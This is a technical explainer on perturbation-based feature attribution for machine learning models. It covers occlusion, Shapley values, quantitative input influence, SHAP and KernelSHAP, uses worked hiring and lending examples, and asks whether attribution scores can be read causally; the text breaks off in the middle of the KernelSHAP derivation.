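# Perturbation-based attribution for machine learning models, and whether its scores can be read causally

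## What does it mean to attribute a model's output to its inputs?

Perturbation-based attribution methods explain a machine learning model's output by changing or removing some of its inputs, recording how the output responds, and turning the responses into one score per input. An applicant rejected by a lender's model might want these scores to learn which entries on her form counted against her. A regulator might want them to find out whether a hiring model depends on gender. Perturbation-based methods only require running the model, whereas gradient-based methods, another large family, require its derivatives to compute how steeply the output changes for a tiny change in each input.

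One can treat a trained model as a fixed function f that takes d features, x = (x₁, …, x_d), and returns a number f(x), such as the probability that a borrower will repay. A feature may be a person's age, a region of pixels or a sentence of a prompt. If the model chooses among several classes, the analyst picks one and takes f(x) to be the model's output for that class. Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, assume "black-box access", meaning that the investigator can give the model any input and read the output without looking inside. An attribution is a list of d scores, one for each feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as a division of credit or blame for a single prediction. Global methods instead score each feature for its part in the model's behaviour over a whole dataset.

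### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest method, occlusion, comes from work on image classifiers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether a network had located the object in a photograph or was responding to the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the image and monitored the classifier's output at each position. If the score for "dog" drops sharply when the square covers the dog and holds steady when it covers the lawn, the output depends on the dog. Occlusion can be applied to any kind of feature.

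To write it down, let D be the set of all features and let v(S) be the expected output when only the features in the set S keep their actual values. The function v is the value function. Occlusion gives feature i the score

a_i = v(D) − v(D∖{i}),

the output with everything in place minus the output with feature i gone. The reasoning is old. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, identify it with John Stuart Mill's method of difference, in which one compares two situations that differ in a single circumstance and credits that circumstance with any difference in the result. Psychologists know the same move as a subtractive counterfactual: would the crash have happened if the driver had not taken that road?

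Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) closely resembles occlusion, but the analyst retrains the model without the feature and compares the performance of the two models. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) distinguishes LOCO, which measures how useful a feature is for training a given type of model, from occlusion, which explains one model that already exists. Suppose two columns of a dataset hold the same information and the trained model depends on only one of them. Occluding that column changes the output a great deal, but retraining without it barely changes performance, because the new model can rely on the other column.

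### The three choices behind every method

Occlusion with a grey square involves several choices. Covert and colleagues examined 26 explanation methods and found that three choices are enough to specify each one: how the method removes features, what quantity it measures, and how it summarizes the effects of many removals in a readable form.

Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so removing a feature means replacing its value with something else, such as a zero, a grey patch, a random value from the dataset, or the output of a generative model. Covert and colleagues count features as removed only if any two inputs that agree on the kept features give the same result, whatever the values of the removed ones. Blurring part of an image fails this test because a blurred mountain is still recognisable as a mountain. Random replacements pass, but researchers must choose whether to draw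 them from the data without regard to the kept features (marginal removal) or from their distribution given the kept values (conditional removal).

Attribution methods usually measure changes in the prediction itself, but some measure changes in its error, either for one input or averaged over a dataset. This choice can change the sign of a feature's score. Suppose a feature raises the predicted probability of repayment from 0.6 to 0.9 for a borrower who then defaults. The feature's score is +0.3 when measured on the prediction but negative when measured on accuracy, because the feature made the prediction worse.

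The results need to be summarized because d features have 2^d subsets, which is more than a million for 20 features and too many for a person to read. Occlusion uses only the full set and the d sets that lack one feature. Another approach is to add single features to an empty input. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple additive model to the outputs for many perturbed copies of the input and reports the fitted coefficients. The most common summary in the survey by Covert and colleagues is the Shapley value, a feature's marginal contribution averaged over all orders in which features can be added.

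The table places six methods in this scheme. They include quantitative input influence (QII), which Datta and colleagues designed for auditing automated decisions; SHAP, a widely used software package built on the Shapley value; and CXPlain, which trains a second model to output the scores. The permutation test, an older global method, shuffles one column of the dataset and measures the resulting loss of accuracy.

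| Method | Removal | Quantity measured | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zero or grey patch | Prediction for one input | Remove one feature |
| CXPlain | Zero | Error for one input | Remove one feature |
| Permutation test | Random value from the data | Error over a dataset | Remove one feature |
| LOCO | Retrain without the feature | Error over a dataset | Remove one feature |
| QII | Random values from the data | Prediction for one input | Shapley value |
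| SHAP | Random values, marginal or conditional | Prediction for one input | Shapley value |

Any removal method can be combined with any quantity and any summary, and Covert and colleagues built more than 60 new methods this way. So two reasonable methods can give different scores for the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, and that a ranking of features means little without knowing the assumptions behind it.

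### Where single removals fail

Removing features one at a time takes little computation, but it can give a plainly wrong answer. Datta and colleagues give the example of a classifier that outputs 1 if a person is old and has a high income, and 0 otherwise. For a young person with a low income, the output is 0. Replacing her age with a random one doesn't change the output, because her income is still low, and replacing only her income doesn't change it either, because she is still young. Both features therefore have an occlusion score of zero, even though they are the only features the classifier uses.

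Suppose the two features are independent and each splits the population evenly. Replacing both at once gives the values "old" and "high" with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, and in that case the class changes. This effect of size 1/4 does not appear at all when the features are removed one at a time.

The problem also arises outside toy classifiers. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier on the "adult" dataset, a standard benchmark of personal attributes, to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They scored each feature by the probability that randomising it would change the person's class. Of the 19,537 people they evaluated, more than half had a score of zero for every feature. Some of these zeros must come from the yes-or-no output, since a predicted probability would often change slightly when the class does not. But many real decisions are yes-or-no decisions, and a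 report that gave most people only zeros would be useless.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, describe the same difficulty using OR. The value of "1 OR 1" is 1, and hiding either value alone leaves the result at 1, so removing one at a time makes both look irrelevant. This is the AND case with the labels reversed. In both cases the features are redundant, because either one is enough to determine the output when the other is removed.

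Removing features one at a time can also overstate their total effect. Consider an old person with a high income under the same AND classifier, whose output is 1. Randomising either feature alone lowers the probability of that output to 1/2, so each feature scores 1/2 and the scores sum to 1. But randomising both lowers the probability only to 1/4, a total drop of 3/4. Because each feature is necessary for the output, occlusion counts their joint effect twice.

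### The Shapley value

Adding features to an empty input, the reverse of occlusion, does not solve the problem. For the young person with a low income, let v(S) be the probability that she keeps her class when only the features in S keep their actual values. Then v(∅) = 3/4, and v(S) = 1 if S contains age, income or both. Whichever feature is added first raises the probability by 1/4, and the second adds nothing. Crediting each feature with what it adds when it is added first gives a total of 1/2, twice the actual increase of 1/4. Occlusion credits each feature with what it adds when it is added last, which is zero.

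The Shapley value averages over the orders. Age comes first in half of them and second in the other half, so its score is ½ × ¼ + ½ × 0 = 1/8. Income has the same score, and the two add up to the 1/4 that needed explaining. (If we score the classifier's raw output instead, each gets −1/8, because youth and a low income both lower the output from its average of 1/4.) Štrumbelj and Kononenko also get 1/8 each for "1 OR 1". For the old person with a high income, age and income each score 3/8, which adds up to the correct 3/4.

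With d features the formula is

φ_i = Σ over all S ⊆ D∖{i} of ( |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ).

The second bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i to the set S, which is how much v changes when i joins S. The fraction in front is the share of all d! orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Datta and colleagues picture people entering a room one by one in random order, each receiving the amount her arrival adds to the value of the group. A person's Shapley value is the average amount she receives over all orders.

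The value comes from economics, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. He derived it from conditions that a fair division ought to meet. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to v(D) − v(∅), the gap between the actual output and the expected output with every feature removed. Symmetry requires two features that contribute equally to every set to have equal scores. The dummy condition assigns zero to a feature that contributes nothing to any set. Additivity requires that when the quantity under study is the sum of two others, as when a model adds the outputs of two smaller models, a feature's score for the sum equals the sum of its two scores. Shapley's theorem states that the formula above is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions. Sobolev's *Shapley value*, in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, lists three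 axioms instead of four because its version of efficiency already forces a dummy's score to be zero.

Not all of these conditions are clearly right for explaining a model. Datta and colleagues accept all of them except additivity, which they think makes little intuitive sense. They find it hard to justify, for example, that doubling the quantity of interest must double every feature's influence. This example seems weak, since switching from fractions to percentage points should multiply every score by a hundred. They also point out that uniqueness can be proved without additivity, using a theorem by H. P. Young that replaces the dummy and additivity conditions with monotonicity: if a feature contributes at least as much to every set in one situation as in another, its score in the first must be at least as high. Efficiency is more open to dispute. The Banzhaf value, which weights all subsets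 equally instead of all orders, drops efficiency and keeps the other conditions, and Covert and colleagues say the choice between it and the Shapley value depends on the use.

Two limits remain under any choice of axioms. The first is that a single number per feature cannot describe an interaction. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) states a desirable requirement, that the scores in any group of features should sum to the change in output when the whole group is removed. The AND classifier shows that this is not always possible. For the young person with a low income, removing either feature alone leaves the output unchanged, so both scores would have to be 0, but removing both features changes the output by 1/4, so the scores would have to sum to 1/4. The Shapley values have the correct sum for the pair but do not match the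 single removals, so the score of 1/8 for age does not predict what happens when age alone changes.

The other limit is that the axioms specify how to divide up v but not how to build it. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example in which a feature that f never uses, and that one would therefore expect to be a dummy, has a non-zero Shapley value. This happens because the feature correlates with one that f does depend on, and the value function in the example lets that correlation affect the score. Whether this counts as an error depends on what one wanted to learn about causes from the score.

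### Three causal questions

In the study of causation, an intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, while an observation only finds it at that value. A falling barometer is a good sign of a coming storm, but intervening by pushing the needle down does not start one. Judea Pearl, whose work formalized causal inference, writes the intervention as do(X = x). A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In the weather example, arrows run from air pressure to both the barometer and the storm, and no arrow connects the barometer and the storm. Air pressure is a confounder, a variable that affects two others and so makes them correlate although neither causes the other.

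Janzing and colleagues use a slightly larger graph, in which a hidden confounder Z affects X₁, X₂ and X₃, and these three affect Y. Observing that X₁ = x₁ is informative about Z, and through Z about X₂ and X₃. The expected value of Y given that observation therefore averages over p(x₂, x₃ | x₁), and mixes the influence of X₁ with that of its companions. An intervention on X₁ cuts the arrow from Z to X₁. Its companions then keep their ordinary distribution, and

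E(Y | do(X₁ = x₁)) = Σ over x₂, x₃ of E(Y | x₁, x₂, x₃) × p(x₂, x₃).

With these tools one can separate three questions that the phrase "why did the model say that?" runs together.

The question of which inputs cause a model's output concerns only the model. Janzing and colleagues distinguish a person's true features from the copies entered into the model, and only the copies cause the output. Changing the age entered for a person, for example, doesn't change their actual age. Anyone who can run the model can intervene on its inputs at will, so confounding among the true features doesn't prevent them from measuring the inputs' effects, and they don't need a theory of how those features affect each other.

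A feature can affect a model's output indirectly, by changing other features in the world. Suppose a loan model takes education and income as inputs. Changing only the education input shows its direct effect on the output. But a person who goes back to college may also earn more, and that higher income can affect the output too. Tracing this indirect effect requires a causal graph of the features, which the model does not contain.

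The features that cause a model's output may not cause the real outcome. If a model predicts infection from body temperature, temperature causes its output. In the patient, infection causes the fever, so cooling the patient does not cure the infection. Covert and colleagues stress this distinction and add that causes in the world are hard to establish from observational data. Running the model more often does not help, because f is the same whether infection causes fever or fever causes infection.

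Some researchers appear to disagree only because they are answering different questions. Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods compute associations, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Janzing and colleagues maintain that a score can be causal without such assumptions if one fills in the removed features by marginal removal. Their claim holds for interventions on the model's inputs. Sarpong and Commey's warning applies when a reader takes the score to be about the person or the outcome, an easy mistake because the input and the feature in the world usually share a name.

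### A hiring example

Datta and colleagues describe a moving company that uses a model to help select workers. Its inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which correlate with each other and with the hiring decision. Which of the two the model depends on matters legally. If it is lifting ability, the company may be able to plead business necessity against a charge of discrimination.

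In a simplified version of this example, L is lifting ability (1 for high, 0 for low) and G is gender (1 for a man, 0 for a woman). Half of the applicants are men, half have high lifting ability, and L and G are equal with probability 0.9. So 45% of applicants are men with high lifting ability, 45% are women with low lifting ability, 5% are men with low lifting ability, and 5% are women with high lifting ability. The model is f(L, G) = L, so it does not use gender. We want to explain its output for a man with high lifting ability (L = 1, G = 1). That output is 1, while the average over all applicants is 1/2.

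Of the model's two inputs, only L causes the output, as the formula for f shows. Gender affects the output through lifting ability if the graph of the world contains an arrow from G to L, but not if the correlation comes from recruitment, say because one agency sends mostly men with warehouse experience and another sends mostly women without it. Both graphs can produce exactly the same four percentages, so we couldn't tell them apart even with more data on L and G or more queries to f. We also can't tell from the example whether strong lifters are better movers, because it contains no record of how anyone did the job.

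## How does quantitative input influence measure what an input does?

The formula f(L, G) = L shows that the hiring model does not use gender, but an auditor usually has no formula and must find this out by experiment. In quantitative input influence (QII), which Datta and colleagues introduced in 2016, the auditor replaces an input with a random value, runs the model again and compares the results. She needs black-box access to the model and a dataset of the people it is applied to.

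### Replacing one input at random

The auditor starts by choosing a quantity of interest, Q, which is a number that describes the model's behaviour, such as the proportion of women it would hire. Let X be a person drawn at random from the population. She then draws a second person, U, independently from the same population, and copies U's value for input i over X's value. X's other values stay as they are. The influence of input i on Q is

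ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ),

where X₋ᵢUᵢ stands for X with input i replaced. This is marginal removal, because the new value doesn't depend on X's other values. In the hiring data, nine men in ten have high lifting ability, but a random replacement for a man's lifting ability is high only half the time.

The choice of Q depends on what the analyst wants to explain. For one person, Q can be the probability that the model classifies her positively. For a group, it can be the proportion of members the model classifies positively. For disparity, it is the absolute difference between that proportion and the proportion for everyone else. The "80% rule" in US employment instead uses a ratio, under which a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the rate for others. Datta and colleagues prefer the difference because the ratio becomes unstable when the model selects few people.

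In the hiring example, the three choices give these scores:

| Quantity of interest | Actual value | After replacing lifting ability | Influence of lifting ability | Influence of gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output for one man with high lifting ability | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Proportion of women hired | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Gap between men and women | 0.8 | 0 | +0.8 | 0 |

The model hires 90% of the men and 10% of the women, but gender has no influence in any row. Lifting ability accounts for the entire gap, and women's actual lifting scores lower their hiring rate by 40 percentage points.

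Signed scores like these can cancel out. If an input helps some members of a group and hurts others equally, its influence on the group's hiring rate is zero. To avoid this, the auditor can measure the probability that replacing the input changes a person's classification. Datta and colleagues call this the probability that the input is pivotal, and they average it over the population to rank inputs by overall importance.

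An auditor can also choose the replacement values instead of drawing them at random. For example, to learn why a lender rejected one applicant and accepted another, the auditor can replace the first applicant's values with the second's.

### Replacing sets of inputs

Because replacing one input at a time gave most people in the income data nothing but zeros, QII also replaces several inputs at once. The influence of a set S is

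ι(S) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ₛUₛ),

where all the replacements come from the same second person. The new values therefore keep their usual correlations with one another but lose any correlation with the values left in place. The marginal influence of input i on top of S is ι(S ∪ {i}) − ι(S), the additional effect of replacing i when the inputs in S have already been replaced. Averaging it over all orders of replacement gives the Shapley value.

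QII removes features from the full input instead of adding them to an empty one. The Shapley scores are the same either way, because removing features in one order is the same as adding them in the reverse order, and the average includes every order.

Other averages are possible. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every size of set, from no other inputs to all of them. The Banzhaf value weights all sets equally, and because most sets contain about half of the inputs, small sets have little effect on it. Datta and colleagues treat the choice as a judgement about which combinations of changes matter. An auditor who knows that only a few inputs could change together might average over small sets alone.

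"Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence" justifies the Shapley value by monotonicity instead of additivity. If someone applies for two loans, and gender consistently affects one decision more than the other, gender must score higher in the report on that decision. This requirement is sensible, but changing the axioms doesn't change the scores. The Shapley value is still additive, so doubling Q still doubles every influence, which was the paper's objection to additivity.

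### The measure that came before

*Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, gives a better reason to distrust additivity. In it, Datta, Datta and colleagues looked for a measure that needs only a dataset of people and the classes a model gave them. They proved that any such measure satisfying additivity, the dummy condition and their version of symmetry must give every feature a score of zero. Their symmetry condition requires that swapping the labels of a feature's values, such as "young" and "old", leaves the scores unchanged.

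The proof uses two classifiers, one that accepts only old people with high incomes and one that accepts only young people with high incomes. Swapping the age labels turns one into the other, so age must have the same influence, c, in both. Their sum accepts everyone with a high income. Age is a dummy feature in the sum, so its score must be zero. By additivity its score is also 2c, so c = 0. Any classifier is a sum of such single-profile classifiers, so age always scores zero. QII avoids this problem because its axioms concern whether a feature is kept or replaced, and nothing requires those two states to be interchangeable.

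Datta, Datta and colleagues replaced additivity with a weaker axiom. If the accepted profiles stay fixed, a feature's influences measured against two separate sets of rejected profiles must sum to its influence measured against both sets combined, and the same must hold with the roles reversed. Only one measure satisfies all the conditions, up to a constant factor. For each person in the dataset, it counts the others who differ from that person only in feature i and received a different class.

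A test of the measure on Google's advertising used 1,200 simulated users with different settings for gender, age and language, who received 32,451 advertisements on a news site. No setting had much influence on the advertisements as a whole. The highest score for any single advertisement was 0.167, for the influence of language on a Spanish-language advertisement that Google showed only to users who had chosen Spanish. This result is unsurprising, but it suggests that the measure can identify a targeted advertisement.

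This test worked because the researchers created every combination of settings themselves. Ordinary datasets rarely contain two people who differ in exactly one respect. In *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2019) report that the 2015 measure gives every pixel a score of zero on a set of 12,156 photographs of faces, because no two photographs differ in only one pixel. QII creates the missing comparisons by querying the model.

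Sliwinski and colleagues object that these queries may involve people who could not exist, and that QII takes a lot of computation. They propose a measure that makes no queries. For a given person, all the other people in the dataset with the same class move the scores towards their own values, and those with a different class move the scores away. Each person's contribution has a weight that depends on their distance from the given person.

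The drawback is that an input can get a substantial score from a model that doesn't use it, as gender does in the hiring example. For the man with high lifting ability, the average scores per applicant are 0.275 for lifting ability and 0.175 for gender, using the weights from the paper's experiments (one over the squared distance). Gender gets its score only because most of the rejected applicants are women.

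### Estimating the scores

An exact Shapley value requires going through every set of inputs, so Datta and colleagues estimate it from random samples. For a quantity that lies between 0 and 1, the estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of samples n satisfies

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

This formula does not depend on the size of the dataset. An error of at most 0.01 with 95% probability requires about 18,400 samples, and Datta and colleagues used 37,000. But a marginal influence can be as low as −1, and this wider range quadruples the number of samples needed. For Shapley scores, 37,000 samples give a 95% probability that the error is at most about 0.014, which is still small.

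On an ordinary computer, a Shapley report on one person from the income data took 7 seconds for logistic regression and 9 seconds for a decision forest, which combines many decision trees. The report took 42 minutes for a kernel support vector machine, a classifier that compares each new case with many stored ones, because each query is slow.

Scores computed from other people's records might also reveal information about those people. Differential privacy limits this by adding enough random noise that no single record has much effect on the published result. For most QII scores the noise can be tiny, because changing one record in a dataset of |D| records moves the score by at most about 2/|D|. Disparity scores for small groups need more noise. Datta and colleagues considered a score useless if the noise exceeded 0.005, which happened 8% of the time for a group of 311 people and 13% of the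 time for a group of 271, but almost never for groups of more than 1,000.

### Withholding gender from the classifier

Datta and colleagues ran their main experiments on two datasets, the "adult" income data and a US survey of people born between 1980 and 1984. They trained classifiers on the survey data to predict whether someone had ever been arrested, using age, gender, race, region, and history of drug use and smoking as inputs. None of the classifiers was in real use.

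They trained each type of classifier twice, with gender as an input and without it, and compared QII with several measures of association between gender and the output. One was mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The results for logistic regression were:

| Measure | Income, with gender | Income, without | Arrests, with gender | Arrests, without |
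|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.045 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| Correlation | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.253 |
| Disparity | 0.286 | 0.295 | 0.298 | 0.301 |
| QII | 0.036 | 0 | 0.135 | 0 |

Withholding gender from the classifier hardly changes the associations, and some rise. The disparity row is harder to interpret because the paper describes it as a ratio in one place and a difference in another, so a rise could mean a narrower or a wider gap. Disparity also changes more for other classifiers, falling from 0.335 to 0.228 for a decision tree on the arrests data. But no measure of association comes close to zero without gender.

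Classifiers without a gender input cannot respond to gender, so their QII scores of zero are not evidence that the method works. The scores with gender included are more informative. Mutual information is about the same in the two datasets, but the influence of gender is between three and nine times as large for the arrests classifiers as for the income classifiers of the same type. Association alone would suggest that both relied on gender about equally.

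In another experiment, Datta and colleagues introduced a known amount of discrimination. They assigned people to random ZIP codes and made some of the codes discriminatory, so that everyone in the protected group who lived there received a negative decision. As the proportion of discriminatory codes grew, the influence of the protected attribute rose almost linearly. In the income data, marital status had been the most influential input, but its influence fell because it made a difference to fewer and fewer people.

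### Which inputs create a gap between groups?

The definition of influence makes an input's score for disparity positive when replacing the input narrows the gap, as with lifting ability in the hiring example. But when Datta and colleagues report their experiments, they call the influence of such an input negative, and their chart labels do the same. Because this reverses the sign in their formula, it is safer to state how the gap changed when they replaced each input.

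In the income data, replacing marital status narrowed the gap between the sexes by 0.09, and replacing sex itself narrowed it by only 0.07. Replacing relationship, which records a person's role in the household, widened the gap by 0.09. In the arrests data, replacing drug history widened the gap between races by 0.08, so the classifier's use of drug history made its decisions more equal, even though drug history correlates with race. Datta and colleagues write that most inputs in the arrests data had this effect, but their chart shows the gap clearly widening for only two of the six, drug history and smoking history.

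"Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence" concludes that an income classifier that did not use marital status and similar inputs would be fairer. This is true of the existing classifier if someone replaces those inputs with random values. But a new classifier trained without them may not be fairer, because it could rely on other features that carry the same information. The paper's own experiment with gender shows how easily this happens.

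They also use these scores to find proxies, inputs that stand in for a protected attribute, and hold that an input with a high influence on disparity must be a proxy. This is often right, but not always. Suppose a classifier has two yes-or-no inputs. The first is a coin toss. The second gives the person's group if the coin landed heads and the opposite group if it landed tails. Neither input alone reveals anything about the group, but together they reveal it completely, so a classifier could use them to accept only one group. Replacing either input would remove the disparity entirely, so both would have the highest possible influence on it, although neither is a proxy by itself.

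### In what sense is the influence causal?

Datta and colleagues describe QII as a causal measure, and this is true of how the model uses its inputs. The auditor assigns the replacement at random, as in a randomised trial, so any systematic change in the output must come from the replacement.

Datta, Sen and Zick give a personal report for Mr Z, a Black man born in 1984. The classifier predicted that he had been arrested, although he had no history of drug use or smoking, both strong indicators of arrest in the data. His race, birth year and gender were the most influential inputs. The researchers conclude that the classifier used his race, and that race was not merely correlated with its output. Someone who wants to challenge the prediction needs to know this. But the report can't show whether being Black makes a person more likely to be arrested in the world, or why, because the experiment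 changes only the classifier's input.

The disparity scores also don't show why inputs are correlated. In the hiring example, lifting ability accounts for the whole gap whether gender affects lifting ability or recruitment produces the correlation between them.

### Later audits

Adler, Falk and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing Black-box Models for Indirect Influence*, wanted an audit that would catch redlining, in which a lender leaves race out of its decisions but uses ZIP codes that reveal it. They note that in the income data, QII ranked marital status first, relationship third and sex ninth, and scored relationship less than half as high as marital status. These two features carry much of the same information, and Adler and colleagues argue that the ranking misses their shared influence. Their own method alters all the other features just enough that nobody could predict the audited feature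 from them, and then measures how much accuracy the model loses.

To compare the two kinds of audit, they built a dataset in which feature B is always twice feature A and feature C is always minus A. Their decision tree used only A. An audit of direct influence gave B and C no influence, whereas their method found that removing either one reduced the tree's accuracy from 100% to 53%, almost the same as removing A. This result is useful for finding out what information reaches a decision. But changing B alone never changes the output, so the drop in accuracy is not a causal effect of B on the tree. It also doesn't show that B affects A in the world, since all three features encode the row number. The disagreement with QII is therefore mostly about what to measure.

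*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) applies the QII experiment to computations inside the model. It describes a bank that uses ZIP codes to infer race and favours white applicants, but hides this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest in one and will probably decline. If the bank balances the offers well, they have no association with race. The influence of ZIP code on disparity is then zero, because there is no racial gap in offers before or after the ZIP codes are replaced. ZIP code still influences the offers themselves, but it would also do so at a bank that used ZIP codes for reasons unconnected with race.

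To tell these banks apart, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues break the program into parts and examine each intermediate result. They call a result a proxy if it and the protected attribute predict each other well. They then replace the result with the one computed for another person chosen at random, and measure how often the final decision changes. A part of the program that passes both tests counts as proxy use. In the bank's case, the tests identify the step that sorts ZIP codes into white and Black areas. To use this method, the auditor needs the program itself. Someone must also decide which proxies are acceptable, since a business may have a legitimate need for some of them.

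The basic replacement experiment is still used in *Discover, Falsify, Revise* (2026), which tests cell models discovered by AI agents by replacing one input while keeping the others. It measures the change in a model's prediction separately from the change in its accuracy, because a model can depend on an input even if that input doesn't improve its accuracy. It takes a score of zero to show only that the prediction didn't change for the replacements tested. The same caution applies to QII, whose replacements usually come from the dataset. If every applicant in the hiring data had filled in the gender field, QII would give gender a score of zero even for a model that rejected anyone who left it blank.

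## How does SHAP define and compute its scores?

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) scores each feature by its Shapley value for a single prediction. It combines two older ideas, estimating Shapley values by random sampling and fitting a simple model to the outputs of a complicated one.

The sampling method comes from Štrumbelj and Kononenko. To score feature i, they draw a random order of the features and a random second input. Features after i in the order take their values from the second input, and features before i keep their own. They run the model on this mixture twice, once with i's original value and once with its value from the second input, and average the difference over many draws. This avoids running the model on all 2^d sets of features, but each pair of runs gives information about only one feature.

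LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, scores all the features with a single linear fit to perturbed copies of the input. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch, 2022) describes the version for tabular data. Each copy becomes a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for every feature whose value is still close to the original. A copy with k zeros has weight exp(−k/α²) in the fit, where α is a width the analyst can set, so copies with many altered features count for little. LIME also penalises large coefficients.

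### One form for six methods

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat an explanation as a small model of its own. They call a method additive if its explanation has the form

g(z) = φ₀ + Σ over i of φ_i z_i,

where z_i is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, φ_i is the feature's score, and φ₀ is the starting value with no features present. Each method also needs a rule for turning a row of ones and zeros into something the model can process. For a photograph, LIME's rule replaces an absent region with an average of the neighbouring pixels.

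Six existing methods have this form. Three already used Shapley values: the sampling method, quantitative input influence (QII), and an older technique that retrains a linear model on every subset of features. The other three are LIME, DeepLIFT, and layer-wise relevance propagation; the last two pass scores backwards through a neural network. Lundberg and Lee had already connected LIME with Shapley values in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016).

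### What the uniqueness theorem fixes

Lundberg and Lee propose three conditions for a good additive explanation:

- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the scores add up to the model's actual output, f(x). This is the efficiency condition, with φ₀ = v(∅).
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the original input has a score of zero. This matters for a word that doesn't occur in a text, but in a table where every feature has a value it has no effect.
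- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much to every set as before, its score must not fall. This is Young's monotonicity condition.

Their theorem states that only the Shapley values satisfy all three properties. They conclude that any additive method that assigns different scores, including LIME with its usual settings, must violate local accuracy or consistency.

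The theorem needs symmetry as a fourth condition to single out the Shapley value, because its three conditions allow more than one answer. Young's original result requires symmetry, but Lundberg and Lee write that it is redundant in their setting. A counterexample is a rule that always adds features in alphabetical order and credits each with what it adds. This rule meets all three conditions: its scores have the correct total, absent features score zero, and a feature whose contributions all grow can't lose credit. For the young person with a low income under the AND classifier, it gives age 1/4 and income 0, whereas the Shapley value gives each of them 1/8.

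Even with symmetry added, the theorem does not determine which value function to use. For the man with high lifting ability in the hiring example, marginal removal gives lifting ability 0.5 and gender 0. Conditional removal gives lifting ability 0.3 and gender 0.2, because knowing that he is a man raises his expected lifting score from 0.5 to 0.9. Both pairs are Shapley values, and each pair adds up to 0.5.

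Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with conditional removal:

v(S) = E( f(X) | X_S = x_S ),

the average output among people who share the person's values for the features in S. This is difficult to estimate, since a dataset may contain nobody else with the same values. They therefore approximate it by treating the features as independent, which turns it into marginal removal. If the model is also linear, a single average input can stand in for the random replacements. As a result, two sets of scores with the name SHAP may answer different questions.

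### The same scores as quantitative input influence

With marginal removal, a person's SHAP scores are identical to the Shapley-averaged QII scores for the same output. In SHAP's v(S) the features in S keep their actual values, while in QII's ι(S) they lose them, so

ι(S) = v(D) − v(D∖S).

Game theorists call ι the dual of v. The effect of replacing feature i after the features in S is then

ι(S ∪ {i}) − ι(S) = v(D∖S) − v(D∖(S ∪ {i})).

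The right-hand side is feature i's contribution to v when i joins the set T = D∖(S ∪ {i}), which has d − |S| − 1 members. The Shapley weight |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! is the same for S and T, so every term in QII's average appears in SHAP's average with the same weight.

QII and SHAP scores agree exactly only if both methods draw replacement values from the same data in the same way. QII can also explain quantities such as the gap in hiring rates between two groups. SHAP has no direct counterpart for these because it explains single predictions.

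Lundberg and Lee acknowledge the connection and call the two sampling methods equivalent when features are independent. SHAP uses marginal removal to approximate a conditional average, and the approximation may be poor if features correlate, whereas Datta and colleagues use it as an experiment on the model's inputs, which does not require independence. The score of 0 for gender is therefore wrong as an estimate of the conditional score, 0.2, but correct as a measure of the gender input's causal effect on the model's output.

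### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee's main computational idea was to find weights that make LIME's linear fit return the Shapley values. The resulting method, KernelSHAP, drops LIME's penalty and gives each set S the weight

π(S) = (d − 1) / ( C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ),

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With four features, the weights are:

| Features in the set | Number of sets | Weight of each |
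|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 / (4 × 1 × 3) = 1/4 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 / (6 × 2 × 2) = 1/8 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 / (4 × 3 × 1) = 1/4 |

LIME's weights fall steadily as more features change. The Shapley kernel gives a set of features and its complement the same weight, and the weights are lowest for sets that contain about half the features.

The formula divides by zero for the empty set and the full set, so their weights are infinite. This forces the linear model to fit both exactly, so φ₀ = v(∅) and the scores add up to v(D) − v(∅). A program can use these two equations to eliminate two of the unknowns. Pelegrina and colleagues instead describe replacing the infinite weights with a large number, such as a million.

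KernelSHAP then chooses the scores that minimise

Σ over S of π(S) × ( v(S) − v(∅) − Σ over i in S of φ_i )²,

subject to the constraint on their total. To see why the solution is the Shapley value, set the derivative for each score equal to a common constant, as the constraint requires, and subtract the equation for feature j from the equation for feature i. Sets that contain both features cancel out. Each remaining set that contains i has a partner of the same size, and so of the same weight, in which j replaces i. Collecting these pairs gives

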